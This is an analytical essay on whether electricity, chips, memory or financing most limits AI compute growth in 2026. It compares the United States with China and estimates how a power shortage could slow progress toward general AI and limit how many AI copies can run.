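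The number of idle chips can also understate a power shortage. Amazon managers have said the company typically buys servers a few months before a data center opens. If the building is late, a buyer can postpone the order, so the shortage reduces chip sales instead of leaving unused chips in warehouses. Morgan Stanley expects that through 2028, US developers will lack about a third of the electricity they would need to run the chips it thinks manufacturers will sell. Manufacturers may sell fewer if buyers see that shortage coming. Bryant notes that Nvidia, despite its incentive to reassure investors, lists shortages of land, power, buildings and capital among the risks to its business.

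American companies have said much less in 2026 about powered buildings standing empty for lack of chips. The closest case is xAI's Colossus 1, which had both power and chips but was worth more to Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had reported in April that Anthropic's servers weren't keeping up with demand and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages.

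A Goldman Sachs trader quoted by Wallstreetcn noted that even A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, still rent for good prices. A B200 does nearly three times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as an A100. If power were the only scarce input, owners would replace their A100s with B200s to get more computation from the same electricity. Some can't, because their buildings lack the right cooling or their customers have long contracts. But the continued use of A100s suggests that new chips, or the money to buy them, are scarce too.

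Powered buildings were probably the tightest limit for the largest American cloud companies in late 2026, but not by a wide margin. A company that suddenly got several more gigawatts would soon have run short of chips.

### Chip packaging and memory

A finished AI chip combines one or more processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins them on a shared base with thousands of tiny connections. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, also does much of this packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the memory. A shortage of packaging or memory can hold up finished chips even when there are plenty of processors.

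This supply is as slow to expand as the supply of turbines. A new chip or memory factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and manufacturers worry that demand will collapse before they recover the cost. TSMC planned to invest $52 to $56 billion in 2026, up from about $41 billion in 2025, but much of the money pays for factories that will open years later.

Memory matters more as AI agents take on longer tasks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens per second the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce. It assumed all the chips ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, and that each answer was 1,000 tokens long.

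| Length of the request | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

The same chips produce one-fortieth as many tokens when requests are 16 times longer, because processing the longer text takes more arithmetic and the chips must read far more from memory. Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could easily meet that demand if requests were short, but perhaps not if they were long.

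Demand is also growing faster than supply. The number of tokens that AI companies process has grown about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expected the capacity to produce them to grow 3.4-fold. Epoch AI's newer *Our latest work* reports that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, though computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Better software and memory can therefore relieve part of a shortage without more power.

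A shortage of tokens doesn't show which input is missing. A customer who reaches a usage limit can't tell whether the company lacked chips or data center space with the power to run them. AI companies also set such limits for commercial reasons. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a customer who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much, but pays the same on a flat plan.

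### Whether investors will keep paying

The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, in its introduction to a panel with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies borrow heavily to buy chips and have much smaller profits than Amazon or Google. In September 2026 a bond for a CoreWeave data center carried 9.25 percent interest, 2.7 percentage points more than similar bonds, according to Wallstreetcn.

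Anthropic's experience suggests that a leading developer can borrow far more than its finances would seem to allow. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion investment in US data centers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

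Investors committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic defaults, the lenders can claim the chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, has promised to cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent. Broadcom's promise explains only part of this difference, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

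Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of computing equipment. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack, the company that rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It also reports that Anthropic and Fluidstack worked with several developers partly to use the grid connections and permits those developers already had, which supports the view that powered sites are scarce.

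This evidence covers only one very successful company, which depends on its suppliers to accept much of the risk. Nvidia has similarly guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's lease obligations. If demand for AI fell, suppliers could lose sales and have to cover large debts at the same time, and lenders might then stop trusting such guarantees.

Even the richest companies are under some financial strain. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures collected by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, was negative $7.6 billion over the year to June, and the company expects it to stay negative for about two more years. Goldman Sachs expects large cloud companies to borrow $420 billion in 2027, over 60 percent more than in 2026.

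Money could become the tightest limit later in the decade. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs use most of the world's AI compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require total investment to more than double annually. If investment were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US economy. Investors could supply that much only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

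### The comparison with China

China has the opposite mix of inputs from the United States. It connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal. About 83 percent of China's new capacity was wind and solar, so the total exaggerates the difference. Applying PJM's discount factors, which CSIS used for the United States, to China's new solar, wind, coal and gas plants gives about 108 GW of dependable capacity. This estimate is rough because China's grid is different, but it is still about seven times the 15 GW that the United States adds each year.

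Yet China has far less AI computing power than the United States. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that China has about 15 percent of world compute. It forecasts that even if China put two-thirds of that into a single national project, the leading American project would have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute.

China's case therefore shows that plentiful electricity isn't enough to lead in AI compute. It doesn't show that chips are the tightest limit in the United States, because the two countries' chip shortages have different causes. Since 2022, US export controls have restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. American companies can legally buy these chips but have to compete for a scarce supply.

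Other differences complicate the comparison. Chinese technology companies invest much less than American ones. Some also rent computing power abroad, so counts of data centers inside China understate how much they use. Poor planning has also wasted capacity. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many of the AI data centers China had rushed to build stood largely unused, partly because they were in unsuitable places.

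Abundant power gives China a way to make up for weaker chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of the company's chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system could do about 1.7 times as much computation as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack but used nearly four times as much power. A developer in a Chinese province with spare electricity could accept that power use, though one in Northern Virginia would struggle to. But Huawei must still make five times as many chips for each system, so extra power only partly makes up for the limits on chipmaking.

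If the United States lifted its export controls, China could probably put many more advanced chips to work quickly. The American lead depends partly on keeping those chips scarce in China, and US power shortages would matter more if the controls failed.

### Why the answer changes with company, place and year

The scarce input has changed several times in less than two years.

| When | Where | What was short |
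|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Chips |
| Autumn 2025 | Microsoft | Powered buildings |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Working compute of any kind |
| June 2026 | AI chip makers | Memory and packaging |
| August 2026 | Some Amazon sites | Power |

Some of these changes reflect differences between companies. Amazon can finance its own chips but needs more power at particular sites. A small cloud company may have a site with power but be unable to get an affordable loan. Anthropic needs compute so soon that it is willing to rent it from a competitor.

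Location matters because chips are much easier to move than grid connections. A developer can send chips from Virginia to Texas in days, so a power shortage in one state limits AI nationally only if other states can't take enough of the work. The Gulf states have energy and money but need American permission to import the best chips. Europe can buy the chips, but the Carnegie Endowment finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site.

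The timing depends on how quickly each input grows. If the world's AI power capacity doubled to 30 GW in 2025, that year's new chips needed 15 GW. Another doubling in 2026 would require 30 GW more. With 72 percent of this new capacity in the United States, American developers would need about 11 GW of new power in 2025 and 22 GW in 2026. The country adds about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, which all new customers must share. On these assumptions, the power needed for new chips would exceed the new supply during 2026, leaving about a third of the need unmet. On-site generation and flexible grid connections can fill part of that gap.

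Chips could again become a tighter limit than power before 2030. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a power shortage assumes that chip sales keep rising, but a memory shortage could hold them back. If turbine makers and utilities then expanded faster than memory makers, developers would have powered buildings without enough chips to fill them, even if American data centers were using far more electricity than they do now.

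## How much a power shortage would slow progress toward general AI

A developer that can't get more power can still improve its models, because chips and algorithms keep getting better. Researchers combine computation and algorithms in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training with that method counts as 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of effective compute. Because capability has tended to rise with the logarithm of compute, the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

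### From slower power growth to slower progress

Frontier training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency perhaps threefold, which together give 13.5-fold growth in effective compute. If chips become 40 percent more efficient each year and training runs 15 percent longer, this takes 2.8 times as much power every year. Suppose developers can get only 1.5 times as much. Compute then grows by 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.15, or 2.4-fold, and effective compute grows 7.2-fold:

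relative pace = log 7.2 ÷ log 13.5 = 76 percent

| Yearly growth in power | Yearly growth in compute | Pace if algorithms still improve threefold | Pace if algorithms slow in step with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 4.5-fold | 100% | 100% |
| 2-fold | 3.2-fold | 87% | 78% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 76% | 59% |
| none | 1.6-fold | 61% | 32% |

At 76 percent of the old pace, an ability five years away would take 6.6 years, and one a year away would take about 16 months. The exact growth rates matter little. With fivefold growth in compute and 3.5-fold growth in algorithms, the pace would be 75 percent.

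The calculation assumes the shortage lasts the whole time and the largest training runs keep the same share of a company's power. It also assumes companies can afford to keep replacing old chips and runs can keep getting longer. If run lengths stopped growing, the pace with no growth in power would be 55 percent instead of 61 percent.

The weakest assumption is that algorithms will improve threefold a year whatever happens to compute. Researchers find better algorithms largely by training many models and comparing the results, so a power shortage would also limit their experiments.

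Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take this dependence to its limit. They assume that experiments are the only thing holding back research, and derive a long-run relationship:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experiment compute

Here λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Because both are constants, when compute grows more slowly, algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, as the last column of the table shows. If power grew 1.5-fold a year, a five-year wait would become 8.5 years.

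When Whitfill and colleagues include human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, they estimate that halving the growth rate of compute would slow progress by about 45 percent instead of 50. But a company whose AI models do research can expand its research labor much faster than it could by hiring.

### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution is economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, a lab short of compute could make up for much of the loss by having more researchers design better experiments. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of useful work. At zero, research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions.

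Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. A simple model that attributes this increase to substitution gives an elasticity of 2.58.

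Their second model counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company can afford. Frontier models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as computation got cheaper. This model gives an elasticity of -0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data aren't good enough to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, which they acknowledge could make their second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

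*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the 11 weeks that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

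The size of the acceleration is uncertain, with estimates from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis. The estimate falls to 1.4-fold when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

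Even a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress would imply that compute still holds research back. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to achieve it. Better algorithms are only one source of capability, so they would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labor and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labor. The easiest ideas would also run out sooner, raising the requirement further. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold productivity gain, close to Cotra's rough figure.

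Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI deserves less of the credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute contributes to the acceleration too. Counting it reduces AI's share to less than half. His calculation uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

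rate of software progress ∝ labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Under this formula, halving research compute slows software progress by 27 percent, and a lab would need 76 percent more labor to make up for it. The formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which lies between the two estimates from Whitfill and Wu.

However, AI researchers need electricity too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists inference compute among the inputs that could hold back automated research. If AI did all the research and a power shortage halved the compute for both experiments and AI researchers, software progress would slow by half instead of 27 percent, because research labor would fall along with experiment compute. Automation would therefore make research more dependent on power, though the slow pace of hiring would no longer limit it.

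METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Outsiders therefore can't tell how METR judged the supply of power and chips.

### Taking power from customers

A company short of power can protect its research by serving fewer customers. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. If it moved half of the custom“share” to research, research compute would rise by 50 percent. With power needs growing 2.8-fold a year, that would make up for about five months of lost growth. Moving all of it would make up for eight months.

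The largest training run has more room to grow, because final runs use at most about an eighth of OpenAI's compute. Shifting a quarter of the compute that serves customers to the largest run would be enough to double it. Shifting three quarters would allow a run four times as large, which is equal to about 16 months of growth in power.

Companies can also outbid other users of AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20 percent and expand their compute a third faster than the world total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. During those years, a national power shortage might affect advertising systems and smaller AI companies more than frontier research.

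Anthropic's behavior in 2026 suggests that customers feel a shortage first. According to *Silicon ceiling* (2026), the company began in March to limit access to its tools at busy times, and it later changed its subscription plans, apparently to reduce use. It still spent most of its compute budget on research. Epoch AI expects a wider shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. Those users might not notice much decline in quality, because small models are improving quickly.

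A company can't neglect its customers for long, though, because their payments and investors' expectations of future sales fund the research. A shortage also raises what customers will pay for compute, so a company gives up more revenue when it uses that compute for research. xAI rented an entire data center to Anthropic instead of using it for its own models. Shifting compute from customers to research can protect frontier work for a year or two, but a company without rich backers may have to cut research first.

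### The first system and millions of copies

Once a company has trained a general AI, it can use the same hardware to run copies of it. *Counting AGIs* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of copies.

Epoch AI's estimate of how many tokens 3.4 million Nvidia chips can produce provides a check on this. Those chips fill about 48,000 racks and, at 140 kilowatts per rack and a PUE of 1.2, would draw about 8 gigawatts. The table assumes each copy writes 35 tokens a second, around 40 times as fast as a human typist.

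| Length of each request | Energy per output token | Power per copy | Copies on a 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.4 J | 14 W | 71 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 1.3 J | 47 W | 21 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 16 J | 560 W | 1.8 million |

Amodei's claim holds in every row, but only for a model that uses as much energy as Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch AI's estimate. The first general AI might be larger or need far more reasoning. If it used 100 times as much energy for the same work, a 1 GW site could run only 18,000 copies on long requests. But agents can reuse text they have already processed, so the energy figures for long requests may be too high.

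Running one AI copy for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take about 165 GW with medium-length requests. With long requests it would take about 2,000 GW, more than half of the world's average electricity use. A power shortage could therefore limit general AI's effect on the economy long after the first such system is built.

Chips already on order could support many copies of AI models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) found in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. In 2025, the models' limited abilities restricted their usefulness more than the supply of electricity did.

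Building general AI and running it are harder to separate if the copies do AI research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies, each at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6 percent of its compute. Based on the energy use in the table, they would need between 0.3 and 11 GW. Even a company short of power could run them at the low end of that range, but at the high end they would compete with its experiments and training runs for power.

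### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues also estimated how long a slowdown would delay particular milestones. They used the time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. At 50 percent reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

If compute follows OpenAI's own spending projections, it will grow at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

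To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same methods, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in ability. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with compute across about four orders of magnitude, but the gains shrank somewhat at the highest levels of compute. If that decline in gains is real, the delay for week-long tasks would grow from two years to seven.

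OpenAI expected its compute growth to slow because of spending, but in this model a power shortage that slowed it equally would have the same effect. The model assumes that AI can't speed up research without more compute for experiments. METR's findings at Anthropic cast doubt on that assumption, so the model's estimated delays are probably too long unless AI researchers also run short of compute.

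METR predicted a milder effect in an earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and greater investment in algorithms to make up for part of the loss.

Forecasts of a compute slowdown have been wrong before. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned that high costs and a limited supply of chips would soon slow the growth of compute, and that the slowdown might already have begun, but growth continued for years. Epoch AI now thinks growth may slow within a few years, but sees no reason for progress to stop, because chips would keep improving and companies could train new models on the compute they had.

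### More compute or new ideas

How long a power shortage would delay general AI depends on how much more effective compute general AI requires. If present methods need a thousandfold more, reaching that level would take 2.7 years at the old pace. It would take 3.5 years if power grows 1.5-fold annually and 4.4 years if power doesn't grow at all, assuming algorithms still improve threefold a year.

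Some researchers think general AI is close. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of Anthropic's acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz cites another extrapolation, by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of that year. If general AI arrives that soon, developers will mostly rely on power plants and data centers that already exist or are under construction. A shortage that began in 2028 would come too late to delay the first general AI, though it could still limit how many copies can run.

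Others think current methods lack something that more compute won't provide. *Slowdown After 2028* points to signs that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. If such training doesn't create sufficiently general new abilities, and the compute available around 2030 isn't enough for general AI, reaching it could take decades. Today's best models still have clear weaknesses. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

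If a missing idea is the main obstacle, more power would help mainly by letting researchers test more ideas. Testing an idea can take little compute. In 2017 the Google researchers who introduced the transformer trained their larger model on eight chips in three and a half days. But the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so a lab limited to small experiments could overlook the next idea of that kind.

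Recent progress doesn't fully fit either view. Lorica reports that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. But Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and much of it pays for experiments that lead to better methods. A power shortage would therefore probably slow Anthropic more by limiting its research than by limiting the size of its largest training run.
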